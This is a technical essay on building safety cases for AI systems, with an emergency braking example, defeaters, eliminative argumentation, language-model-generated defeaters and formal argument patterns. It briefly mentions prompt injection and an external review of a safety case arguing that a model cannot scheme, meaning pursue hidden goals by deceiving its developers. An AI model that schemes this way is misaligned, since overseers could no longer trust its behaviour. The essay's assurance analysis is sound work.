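# Safety case patterns and compositional operators for AI systems under uncertainty

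## What a safety case is and which uncertainties it must handle

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, defence equipment and medical devices, often because a regulator will not approve the system without one. A similar document about some other property, such as security, is called an assurance case. AI developers have recently taken up the idea. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

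### An emergency braking system and its claim

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, work with the example of automated emergency braking in a car. The system senses the road, assesses the situation and overrides the driver when a collision is close. It is an everyday technology: according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), manufacturers now fit some form of it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. A fuller version, with safeguards that Rueß and Burton also discuss, has five components:

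- a camera network, which is a neural network that detects vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images;
- a lidar network, which detects the same objects from the distance measurements of a laser scanner;
- a controller, which decides from the detected objects whether and how hard to brake;
- a monitor, which checks during driving that the controller's chosen action keeps the car in a safe state;
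- a conventional fallback, a braking function with no learned parts, which takes over when the monitor's check fails.

The top claim of the safety case could be that, on paved public roads free of snow and ice, by day or night, at speeds up to 80 km/h, the braking system produces fewer than one hazardous behaviour per 10⁹ hours of operation. The roads and the speed are invented for illustration. The limit follows a sample figure from Rueß and Burton, who do not specify the unit of time. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need a thousand days to accumulate that many hours, so no test programme before sale can confirm the claim by driving alone. The safety case must therefore argue for the claim from the more limited evidence that engineers can collect.

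Rueß and Burton also state the goal without a number. Let S be the safety envelope, the set of states of the car and its surroundings that are known to be safe, and let EB be the effect of emergency braking. The system is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from any state in the envelope leaves the car in the envelope. The risk limit sets how often the real system may break this rule.

### The parts of the argument, in two notations

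A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system that the argument tries to justify. Evidence is a test result, analysis, proof, record or expert judgement that supports a claim. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) explains that an argument step justifies one claim from evidence or lower-level claims, and that steps chain together because the conclusion of one is a premise of the next. The warrant is the reason the premises of a step justify its conclusion. Context specifies the setting and defines the terms. An assumption is a statement that the step depends on but the argument does not support.

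Two graphical notations are in wide use. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, now defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The consultancy Adelard developed Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE). Here is the top of the braking argument in both.

| Content | In GSN | In CAE |
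|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one hazardous behaviour per 10⁹ hours | Goal G1 (rectangle) | Claim |
| Paved public roads, no snow or ice, up to 80 km/h | Context C1, attached to G1 | Text inside the claim |
| Argue over each hazard | Strategy S1 (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The rates of the separate hazards add up to at least the total rate | Justification J1 (oval marked J) | Warrant, inside the argument |
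| There are only two hazards | Assumption A1 (oval marked A) | Side-warrant |
| Missed or late braking: below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | Goal G2 | Subclaim |
| Braking without cause: below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | Goal G3 | Subclaim |
| A fault tree analysis for each hazard, which calculates how component failures combine to cause it | Solutions Sn1 and Sn2 (circles) | Evidence |

The warrant is that two rates below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ sum to less than 10⁻⁹. The argument depends much more on the assumption, because if the system can also release the brakes halfway through a stop, the top claim may be false even if both subclaims are true.

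GSN and CAE are more similar than they look. GSN arrows run from a claim down to its support and CAE arrows run up, but both notations let an author leave out the middle of a step: GSN allows a line straight from goal to subgoal, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists the argument node as optional, although Rushby describes CAE as stricter than that about steps between claims. He objects to the omission because each reader may then assume a different warrant. Context nodes can also be read in different ways. A reader could take C1 as a definition of the words "given setting", or as a further claim that no one will ever drive the car faster than 80 km/h with the system switched on. Only the second reading needs evidence, and Rushby favours treating context as definition only. The GSN standard warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument.

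### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its plant designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. These early safety cases were narratives that explained a design and the reasons for it. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that safety law set goals and leave the methods to those who create the risk. The offshore oil industry kept an older permit system until an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended safety cases, and Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade of their adoption. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes after the disaster.

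Safety cases came to include an explicit argument because of computers. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the British safety case had no good way to fit a computer system into a narrative, so they began to require an argument that explained how the evidence met the goals. For years these arguments were buried in long prose that reviewers had to annotate before they could follow it. Frustration with this format led to GSN and CAE.

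A prescriptive standard instead lists activities to perform or items to produce. DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software adequate. Its record is excellent. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements. But a good record is evidence about systems like the past ones, and only weak evidence about a new kind of component.

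American regulation of automatic emergency braking specifies the test results a car must achieve. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the rule covers intervention at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and that the regulator has just proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. A safety case has to argue that the tests represent the roads the car will drive on, but a car could pass every test without anyone having made that argument.

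### Uncertainty about the car and about the argument

Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the example of a fair coin toss, which no amount of data makes predictable. For the braking system, whether a child will run out from between parked cars in the next second is also aleatory. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the engineers have only forty images of pedestrians with umbrellas on rainy nights, they do not know how often the camera network misses such people, but they could find out by collecting more images. More data would not help them predict whether the child will run out, so they have to shorten the system's reaction time or lower the permitted speed.

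Rueß and Burton describe epistemic uncertainty as the "unknown unknown", which seems too narrow because the engineers in the example know that they are short of umbrellas.

A safety case must handle uncertainty about how the system will behave, such as whether it will stop in time for a cyclist who swerves, and uncertainty about the argument itself, such as whether the system has only the two hazards the argument assumes. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) calls the second kind assurance uncertainty and includes in it doubts about the evidence, the reasoning, the choice of top claim, and whether the argument will stay valid over time.

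The same paper attributes part of this uncertainty to the gap between the actual failure rate and the rate testers estimate. If f(x) is the chance that the camera network fails in situation x, and p(x) is the share of real driving in which x occurs, then the actual failure rate is Σ p(x)·f(x). Testers rarely know p, so they take n sample situations and compute the plain average (1/n)·Σ f(xⱼ), which treats every sample as equally likely on the road.

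Suppose the network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 5% on rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 1% of the test images, the measured miss rate is about 0.15%. In a city where they make up 20% of encounters, the actual rate is about 1.1%, or about seven times as high. The network is the same in both cases, and the error comes from assuming that the test images resemble the city. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

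A safety case has to keep the probability of an accident separate from confidence, the degree of justified trust in a claim, because an engineer can have very little confidence in a claim of a very low accident rate. Assurance 2.0, a framework for writing assurance cases, has separate tools for the two. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), it uses theories that carry uncertainty from one quantity to another, such as from the probability that software is free of faults to its reliability. It also uses methods for passing confidence up the argument and a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a warrant. The choice of top claim is also a source of uncertainty.

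### Why learned components strain older practice

Traditional safety engineering kept many of these uncertainties small from the start. Rueß and Burton write that it relied on a human operator who could take over, deterministic behaviour that engineers could test, a well-defined setting, and a correct and complete specification before operation began. Emergency braking cannot rely on a human operator, because it must react faster than any driver can.

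Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so the training images for a pedestrian-detection network serve as its specification, with whatever gaps they have. The network can therefore run exactly as its developers built it, with no bug or broken hardware, and still miss a pedestrian. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for electronic systems, concerns hazards from faults, while the newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, from the limits of the function itself.

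Open environments make those gaps hard to find. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, caused by a rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Developers can collect millions of driving scenarios but have no clear way to tell when they have enough.

Developers of general-purpose models also learn what a model can do only after training it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that some weaknesses appear only in tests that resemble deployment. One is prompt injection, in which text planted in a model's input diverts it from its instructions. They add that many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update after the safety case is finished. The camera network has a narrow job, so its abilities are less likely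 to surprise its developers, but a carmaker that buys the network from a supplier has the same problem with updates.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older practice still applies. Rueß and Burton write that traditional techniques are not applicable to learning systems in open environments, and Lee and colleagues call the traditional logic insufficient on its own. Feakins and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that AI safety researchers borrowed the safety case but neglected one of its most valuable features, the record of careful decisions from the start of development onward, in favour of tests on the finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made during development, not because the test flights happened not to crash.

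These positions differ less than they seem to. Fixed lists of activities and complete advance specifications fit neural networks badly, but the form of claim, argument and evidence fits them well enough that Rueß and Burton build their proposal on it, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system.

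### A library of argument steps and three kinds of operator

Rushby's largest worry about custom safety cases is that few people review each one, so he recommends building most of them from templates that a whole community has examined. Similarly, Rueß and Burton want a library of argument steps for AI that experts have validated in advance, with operators to instantiate them (fill in the details of a particular system) and compose the results into a full case. Reusable argument structures with blanks for these details are called patterns. The ultimate goal is a stock of pre-certified components, each with its own argument, from which engineers assemble a system and its safety case together.

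The engineers manage uncertainty throughout by identifying its sources, estimating each one, tracing it from sensor to brake, and adding safeguards until the total uncertainty is tolerable. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and Rueß and Burton suggest a companion principle of being as certain or confident as reasonably possible.

A compositional operator is a rule for building something larger from smaller pieces, which in this programme can be arguments, confidence values or parts of the car. An argument operator joins the safety cases for the camera network and the lidar network under a single claim about perception, with a warrant for why the two together suffice. A confidence operator calculates how much engineers should trust the joint claim from how much they trust each case. An architecture operator changes the system itself by adding a monitor,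 a fallback or a second channel (another component that can perform the same safety function, such as the lidar).

Only the architecture operator changes how the car behaves on the road, and an analysis using the other two can easily overstate what that change has achieved. Suppose each network misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same person once in a million cases. If dense fog causes most of the misses in both, the figure is closer to one in a thousand, and multiplying the two rates understates it by a factor of nearly a thousand. In 2022, Rueß and Burton asked when two networks that each meet their specification reduce uncertainty together, but left the question open. They wrote that compositional design operators existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but that AI systems had no comparably comprehensive theory, and they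 called their own outline sketchy and speculative in places.

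## How evidence supports a claim and how doubts rebut it

Suppose the engineers put the braking system through a long simulated drive and it passes. Passing is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed. In *Assurance 2.0*, which introduced the framework of that name, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) therefore require evidence to distinguish a claim from its negation, which they call the counterclaim.

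### Evidence that separates safe from unsafe

Let C be the claim that the system is safe, ¬C the counterclaim that it is not, and E the evidence that it passed the test. The likelihood ratio is P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C), the chance that a safe system passes divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. By Bayes' rule, the odds on C after the system passes equal the odds before the test times this ratio.

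Suppose an engineer starts with a probability of 0.5 that a system is safe, or odds of 1 to 1. A safe system passes test A with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The odds are then 1.9 to 1, which is a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. A safe system also passes test B with probability 0.95, but an unsafe one passes it with probability only 0.05. The ratio is 19, so passing test B instead would raise the probability from 0.5 to 19/20, or 0.95.

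A confirmation measure puts a number on how strongly evidence supports a claim, as distinct from how probable the claim is. One popular measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)).

It is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a safe system passes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
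| Chance that an unsafe system passes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.9 | 19 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim measure | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Probability of safety after a pass, starting from 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Probability of safety after a pass, starting from 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The last row shows why the final probability is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. An engineer who was 90% sure before test A ends at 94%, almost as high as a neutral engineer after test B, but test A added only four percentage points.

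Nobody knows exactly how often an unsafe braking system would pass a given test, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgements. They care more that engineers consider the counterclaim at all. Their example is a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct. Suppose the only evidence for an oracle is that it worked well on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. An oracle that is unsound for the new version could have worked just as well on the old one, so they set the measure at zero. The evidence has no bearing on the requirements that changed, though zero seems harsh when most of the requirements are the same.

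Repeating a test adds less evidence than it appears to. If a second pass on test A were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by 1.9 again and raise the probability from 0.66 to 0.78. But if the second run uses similar scenes, an unsafe system that passed once will almost certainly pass again, and the probability stays near 0.66. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) derives the rule that further evidence should be a result that would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but not if the claim is also true. After many successful tests, such a result might come from an analysis of the code.

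Evidence can also strongly support the wrong claim. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in its returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted, so the higher figure for the fuselage was not a reason to put armour there. Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to argue for two separate steps. The first establishes what the engineers measured, such as "the camera network found 99.85% of the pedestrians in the test images". The second argues from that measurement to a useful claim, such as "the camera network finds pedestrians on the road", and needs its own justification.

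### Deductive steps and their side conditions

The steps higher up combine claims into larger claims. A step is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever its subclaims are true, and inductive if the subclaims only make the parent likely. The top step of the braking argument is deductive only if it includes the statement that there are just two hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a statement a side-claim. If W is the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ are the subclaims and C is the parent, then the step has the form

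(W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C.

In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims in every reasoning step should eventually guarantee the parent claim. If they only suggest it, Bloomfield and Rushby argue, then either the reasoning is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. They also allow only five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts (decomposition), replacing it with a claim about something else (substitution), making a vague claim precise (concretion), calculating one quantity from others, and bringing in evidence.

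Side-claims give the engineers an explicit list of their assumptions. A reviewer who doubts a step can challenge its side-claim instead of guessing the author's warrant. Software can check that every claim traces down to evidence or to a declared assumption. While the case is unfinished, the engineers can mark a gap with an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here", so that nobody forgets it.

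Making every step deductive adds claims that need support, some of which are very hard to support. For the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that people diligently followed a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. But diligent people can miss a hazard, so the support for the side-claim is itself inductive. Moving the uncertainty into a side-claim lets reviewers find it but does not reduce it. A case made entirely of deductive steps can therefore look more certain than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that both the premises and the conclusion are only "reasonable or plausible".

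Deductive arguments are hardest to make for learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind traditional systems whose developers understand almost completely how they work, and they leave AI to other papers. To argue deductively from good results on test images to good results on the road, engineers need a side-claim that the images represent the road in every respect that matters to the camera network, but nobody knows what all those respects are.

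### Three doubts about pedestrian detection

A defeater can attack any part of an argument. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues sort defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim, an undermining defeater attacks evidence, and an undercutting defeater attacks a warrant. Other authors use the terms differently. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, also use "undercutting" when the evidence is insufficient.

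The braking system can serve as an example, with invented figures. The claim is that the camera network misses at most 0.2% of the pedestrians it encounters, and at most 1% of any one group of pedestrians. The evidence is a test on labelled images in which the network missed 0.15% of pedestrians. The warrant is that the images resemble the roads where people will drive the car.

An engineer attacks the warrant by objecting that the test images may include too few rainy nights. The network misses 5% of pedestrians on such nights, compared with the usual 0.1%. The claim holds only if rainy nights make up at most about 2% of encounters, and the engineer finds that they make up 20% in one city where the carmaker plans to sell the car. In the vocabulary of Assurance 2.0, this finding sustains the defeater (the engineer's objection), and the team must change the argument, the car or both. They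 could exclude rainy nights from the claim's setting, or train the network on more images of rainy nights and test it again. If it then missed only 0.3% of pedestrians on such nights, the overall miss rate in that city would be 0.14%. The team then keeps the defeater in the case, marked as addressed, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer.

A reviewer suspects that the people who labelled the test images overlooked some pedestrians, so the test could not count the network's failures to detect them. The reviewer argues that the labellers had only the camera images, and that a pedestrian who is hard for the network to detect is often hard for a person to see. The test engineers respond with a second-level defeater, which attacks a premise of the reviewer's argument. The labellers also had laser scans, and an audit against those scans found that the labels omitted only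 2 of 20,000 pedestrians. Even if the network missed every pedestrian the labels omit, its miss rate would rise only from 0.15% to 0.16%. This refutes the reviewer's defeater, and the original claim stands. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) note in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that answering "not A" with "not not A" only returns the argument to A, so the second-level defeater has to raise a different concern.

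A tester discovers that the network misses three in ten people in full animal costumes, which contradicts the part of the claim about groups. Such people may be one in a million of those the car encounters, so the team decides not to retrain the network. It can accept the flaw as a residual doubt if it shows that the likelihood of harm, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below a threshold for concern. The team must also count its residual doubts, because ten small ones may be tolerable together when a hundred are not. The software for Assurance 2.0 treats an accepted doubt as false, even though the team knows this one is true. Rewording the claim to exclude people in costumes would be more honest.

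While a defeater is open, the claim it attacks and every claim above it count as unsupported. The higher claims do not count as false, because they can be true for other reasons. For example, if the camera network misses a pedestrian, the lidar network may still detect her.

A large case can have more defeaters than its authors can investigate at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests ordering them by how much they could damage the top claim and the argument's logic, how likely they are to prove true, and how much work they would take to resolve.

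### Countercases and eliminative induction

Engineers who have spent years on a system tend to notice the evidence in its favour. As one remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020 that a different team could write a countercase, an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. For the braking system, the countercase would argue that there is at least one hazardous behaviour per 10⁹ hours. Writing a countercase is easier than writing the original case because one serious flaw is enough. But a fully independent team may raise objections unrelated to the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases were when they proposed them.

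Eliminative induction goes further and makes removing doubts the main argument. Francis Bacon proposed it in 1620 as a way to establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein adapted it to assurance under the name eliminative argumentation. Engineers start from the statement that the system is unsafe, list the ways that could be true, and try to refute each one. The method has been used on a large case, the Machine Protection System of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which keeps unstable particle beams from damaging the collider. The argument for that system has about 500 nodes and 105 potential defeaters.

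This approach expresses confidence as a count, not a probability. Engineers write i|n when they have eliminated i of the n doubts they identified. If they have eliminated eight of ten doubts about a car's pedestrian detection, their confidence is 8|10. If someone then identifies another doubt, their confidence falls to 8|11, even though the car has not changed. The count also gives trivial and serious doubts the same weight.

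### Knowing when to stop

By this count, a team that removes every doubt it thought of has complete confidence, whether it thought of three or ten. Bloomfield and Rushby set a more demanding standard, which they call indefeasibility. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby takes it from philosophers' attempts to say when a belief is well justified. People should be so sure of their justification that no new information would make them revise their opinion or, more realistically, that they cannot imagine any that would. Indefeasibility also determines when an Assurance 2.0 case is finished, which is when its authors have dealt with every doubt they know of and are confident that no other doubt would change the decision.

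The obvious objection to requiring indefeasibility is that nobody can know whether every relevant doubt has been found. The doubts people can imagine depend on who they are and what they have seen. Before a car in autonomous mode hit a white truck against a bright sky, its engineers might honestly have said that they could think of nothing more to check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) write that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts that nobody knows about. By that standard, no safety case for a car on an open road could pass. Rushby replies that the criterion is a test of justification, not knowledge, since certainty about the truth would require omniscience. This reply is philosophically reasonable, but it does not give engineers a way to tell whether a search for doubts was thorough.

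Deductive steps help a little because they break the question of whether anyone has missed something into smaller ones, such as whether the list of hazards is complete. Comparing independent searches also helps. Suppose two teams each find twenty defeaters in the braking case, and ten are the same. Each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that there are about forty in all, including ten that neither team found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. For a safety case, the estimate is probably too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

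In practice, few teams search this carefully. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) describes the search as unstructured and offers seven broad categories of defeater as a starting point. Teams also keep poor records of defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter et al., 2026) reviews 46 papers and proposes 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including how it was found, why it was dismissed (if it was), and what event should prompt the team to reconsider it.

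Outside reviewers often find problems that a safety case's developers missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals by deceiving its developers. Two reviewers each examined every element of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. They found unresolved defeaters, missing side-warrants and an incomplete top claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers for every case about a frontier AI system, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own work. However, outside reviewers cannot show that they have found every doubt.

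### Asking language models for doubts

A language model can quickly produce objections to a safety case, called defeaters, and may raise some that the engineers would miss. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo nine fragments of published assurance cases, eight from the Large Hadron Collider and one from air traffic control. They varied whether the prompt included a worked example and background on the system. Two assessors rated the defeaters from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). The average was 4.72 with neither aid, 4.00 with background alone, 3.89 with both and 2.94 with the example alone. Even the best prompt produced only moderately reasonable defeaters. Adding background to the example made them worse, but nine fragments are too few to explain why.

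The people who wrote these fragments had recorded 20 defeaters, which served as the reference answers. Sixteen attack a claim, mostly by naming a failure such as a loss of power, and only two attack a warrant. So the study provides little evidence about whether a model can find doubts like the one about rainy nights, where every component works as designed but the inference is wrong.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a language model generated. About 52% gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases and included about 32% of the generated defeaters. The practitioners and the model each found defeaters that the other missed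 (about 23% and 30%, respectively).

Viger argues that the risk of a model inventing defeaters is small because an invented defeater creates false doubt, not false confidence. This is true of each defeater, but a long list of them may still create false confidence, because an engineer who has answered forty plausible objections may well stop looking for others.

It is also hard to say which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined the ratings that two reviewers had given Viger's 171 defeaters. Agreement between the reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the reasons given for the defeaters of a cruise control system, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance. This is partly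 because both reviewers gave most of these reasons the top grade, which makes agreement by chance very common.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers on the defeaters that the reviewers had graded alike. The classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. But a classifier trained on the agreed cases has mostly learned the easy ones. The reviewers also barely agreed overall, so matching their grades is weak evidence that a defeater is worth investigating.

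Models can also review a case as a whole. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four models apply them to assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found some real problems but also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

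The most sceptical assessment is *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025). They surveyed 14 works, six of which proposed using models to generate defeaters, and concluded that the studies had not shown the models to be effective. The test cases were small academic examples that the models may have seen in training. Many published defeaters were ordinary failure conditions, which a conventional safety analysis should find anyway. Graydon and Lehman also warn that supervising a model's output is a different task from thinking the argument through, and nobody has measured how well engineers supervise.

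The models in these studies are now several generations old, and current ones very likely find more real defeaters and invent fewer. Graydon and Lehman's best question is whether engineers with a language model do better than engineers with a good checklist of known defeaters. None of these studies made that comparison, and it would still be needed with a stronger model.

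## How a reusable argument pattern is defined and filled in

Engineers reused safety arguments long before anyone wrote down rules for doing so. *Safety Case Patterns* (Kelly and McDermid, 1998) describes how they copied text from older safety cases, along with its assumptions. For example, a carmaker that copied an argument from a motorway braking system might also copy the premise that there are no pedestrians on the road. Nobody tracked the copies, so an engineer who found a flaw in an argument could not tell which other safety cases contained it.

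A safety case pattern is a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram with blanks to fill in, together with a description of how to use it. Kelly and McDermid took the idea from software engineering, where programmers recorded proven designs as "patterns". The programmers had taken it from the architect Christopher Alexander.

### What a pattern records

A pattern's description covers its name, purpose and origin, the role of each node, how to fill in the blanks, known uses and related patterns. For safety, the most important entries are "applicability", which lists the conditions for using the pattern, and "consequences", which lists what engineers still have to show after using it.

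Kelly and McDermid document in full a pattern for arguing that a system's risks are as low as reasonably practicable. The pattern sorts hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible. For each tolerable hazard, engineers must show that it comes with some benefit, that they have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive. The pattern applies only where people accept this principle for judging risks, and its users need workable definitions of the three classes and of "disproportionate". Kelly and McDermid warn against leaving gaps between the classes, because the argument would not cover a hazard that fell into one. After applying the pattern, users still have to support up to six kinds of claim.

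The instructions in this example mistakenly use "tolerable" for "intolerable" in the condition that the hazard log is enough to show that a system has no intolerable risks if none were ever present. The slip is harmless because the next sentence makes the meaning clear. But a serious mistake in a published pattern could spread to every safety case that uses it. A correction could also reach all of those cases if someone kept a record of them.

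### Devices for leaving things open

GSN patterns use five devices to leave parts of an argument open:

- A typed parameter is a blank that accepts one kind of value. The blank in "{hazard} is acceptably managed" accepts a hazard but not a date.
- Multiplicity repeats part of the argument, such as once for each hazard in the log.
- An optional part appears once or not at all. A claim about towing, for example, belongs only in the safety case of a car that can tow.
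- A k-of-m choice offers m ways to support a claim and requires k of them.
- Recursion applies part of the pattern again to its own results.

Early versions of GSN confused choices with optional parts. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), the current version defines choice separately. If a choice has no label, whoever fills in the pattern may use one or more of its branches.

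Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* combines choice with recursion in a pattern that follows a software design from its general requirements down to its details. At each level, engineers must support every safety requirement with evidence at that level, an argument that the next level down meets the requirement, or both. If they argue from the next level, they apply the same pattern there.

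### A definition exact enough for software

For years, tools could only copy a pattern's diagram and leave engineers to replace the blanks by hand. To automate this work, two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center gave patterns a mathematical definition in 2013, in Denney and Pai's *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*. They extended it in a longer report, Denney and Pai's *Safety Case Patterns* (2015). A pattern consists of six things, ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩:

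- N is the set of nodes.
- l gives each node's type and text.
- p gives the name and type of the blank in a node, if it has one.
- m gives the number of times each link may repeat, as a range. An optional link has the range 0 to 1.
- c gives the number of branches that engineers may take at each choice, also as a range.
- → is the set of links. One link can lead to several alternative nodes.

A finished argument has to meet stricter rules. It must be a tree with a goal at the top, so it contains no loops and every other node has exactly one parent.

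Four operations turn a pattern into an argument. Engineers or software can fill in a blank, select branches at a choice, make copies of a repeated part, or unroll a loop by attaching a new copy of the part it returns to. Denney and Pai define the meaning of a pattern as the set of all arguments these operations can produce. The order of operations matters because selecting a branch before unrolling a loop puts that branch in every copy, while unrolling first allows a different branch in each copy.

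Each pass through a loop in a pattern creates a new claim, usually about something smaller, so the loop is not circular reasoning. But the loop must be able to end. Suppose a pattern's only support for the claim that a hazard is managed is that each of its lower-level hazards is managed. Engineers could then split hazards forever without reaching evidence. Denney and Pai's hazard pattern avoids this by also letting engineers argue from a hazard's causes or from measures that mitigate it.

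Denney and Pai require patterns to be well founded, which rules out arguments that can never end. A path from every node to evidence is not enough, because a strategy might require both a test report and another round of the same strategy. Their condition is that if node a inevitably leads to some node in a set B that does not contain a, then the nodes in B must not all lead inevitably back to a. The condition uses a set because an argument with choices could otherwise move between several loops without ever leaving them.

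The printed formula for "inevitably" is not quite right because it concerns only paths of some length n, which makes it trivially true when no path is that long. Read literally, it would reject even a simple pattern with no loops. The examples make the intention clear, but in 2015 Denney and Pai had not yet defined an automatic check for the condition, so a person had to judge whether each loop could end.

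They add two simpler conditions. Any part of a pattern that repeats must lead to a blank, so that the data determine the number of copies, and no node may end up with two parents.

### Filling in a pattern for the braking system

Here is a small pattern that argues hazard by hazard, with the blanks in braces:

- **Top goal:** {system} produces fewer than one hazardous behaviour per 10⁹ hours.
- **Assumption:** The hazard log lists every hazard.
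- **Justification:** The limits for the separate hazards add up to no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- **Strategy:** Argue over each hazard in {hazard log}.
- **Goal, repeated for each hazard:** {hazard} occurs less often than its limit.
- **Context for that goal:** The limit is {rate} per hour.
- **Evidence for that goal:** {analysis}.

The assumption and the justification are attached to the top goal and have no blanks. Denney and Pai call such fixed nodes boilerplate. The rate has its own node because their definition allows only one blank per node.

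Suppose the engineers have realised that the braking system could also release the brakes halfway through a stop. They add this third hazard to their log and divide the total limit again. The algorithm needs the pattern and a table of values:

| Join point | System | Hazard log | Hazard | Limit per hour | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Braking system | Log 1 | Missed or late braking | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fault tree 1 |
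| Strategy, Log 1 | | | Braking without cause | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fault tree 2 |
| Strategy, Log 1 | | | Releasing the brakes mid-stop | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fault tree 3 |

The algorithm processes one row at a time:

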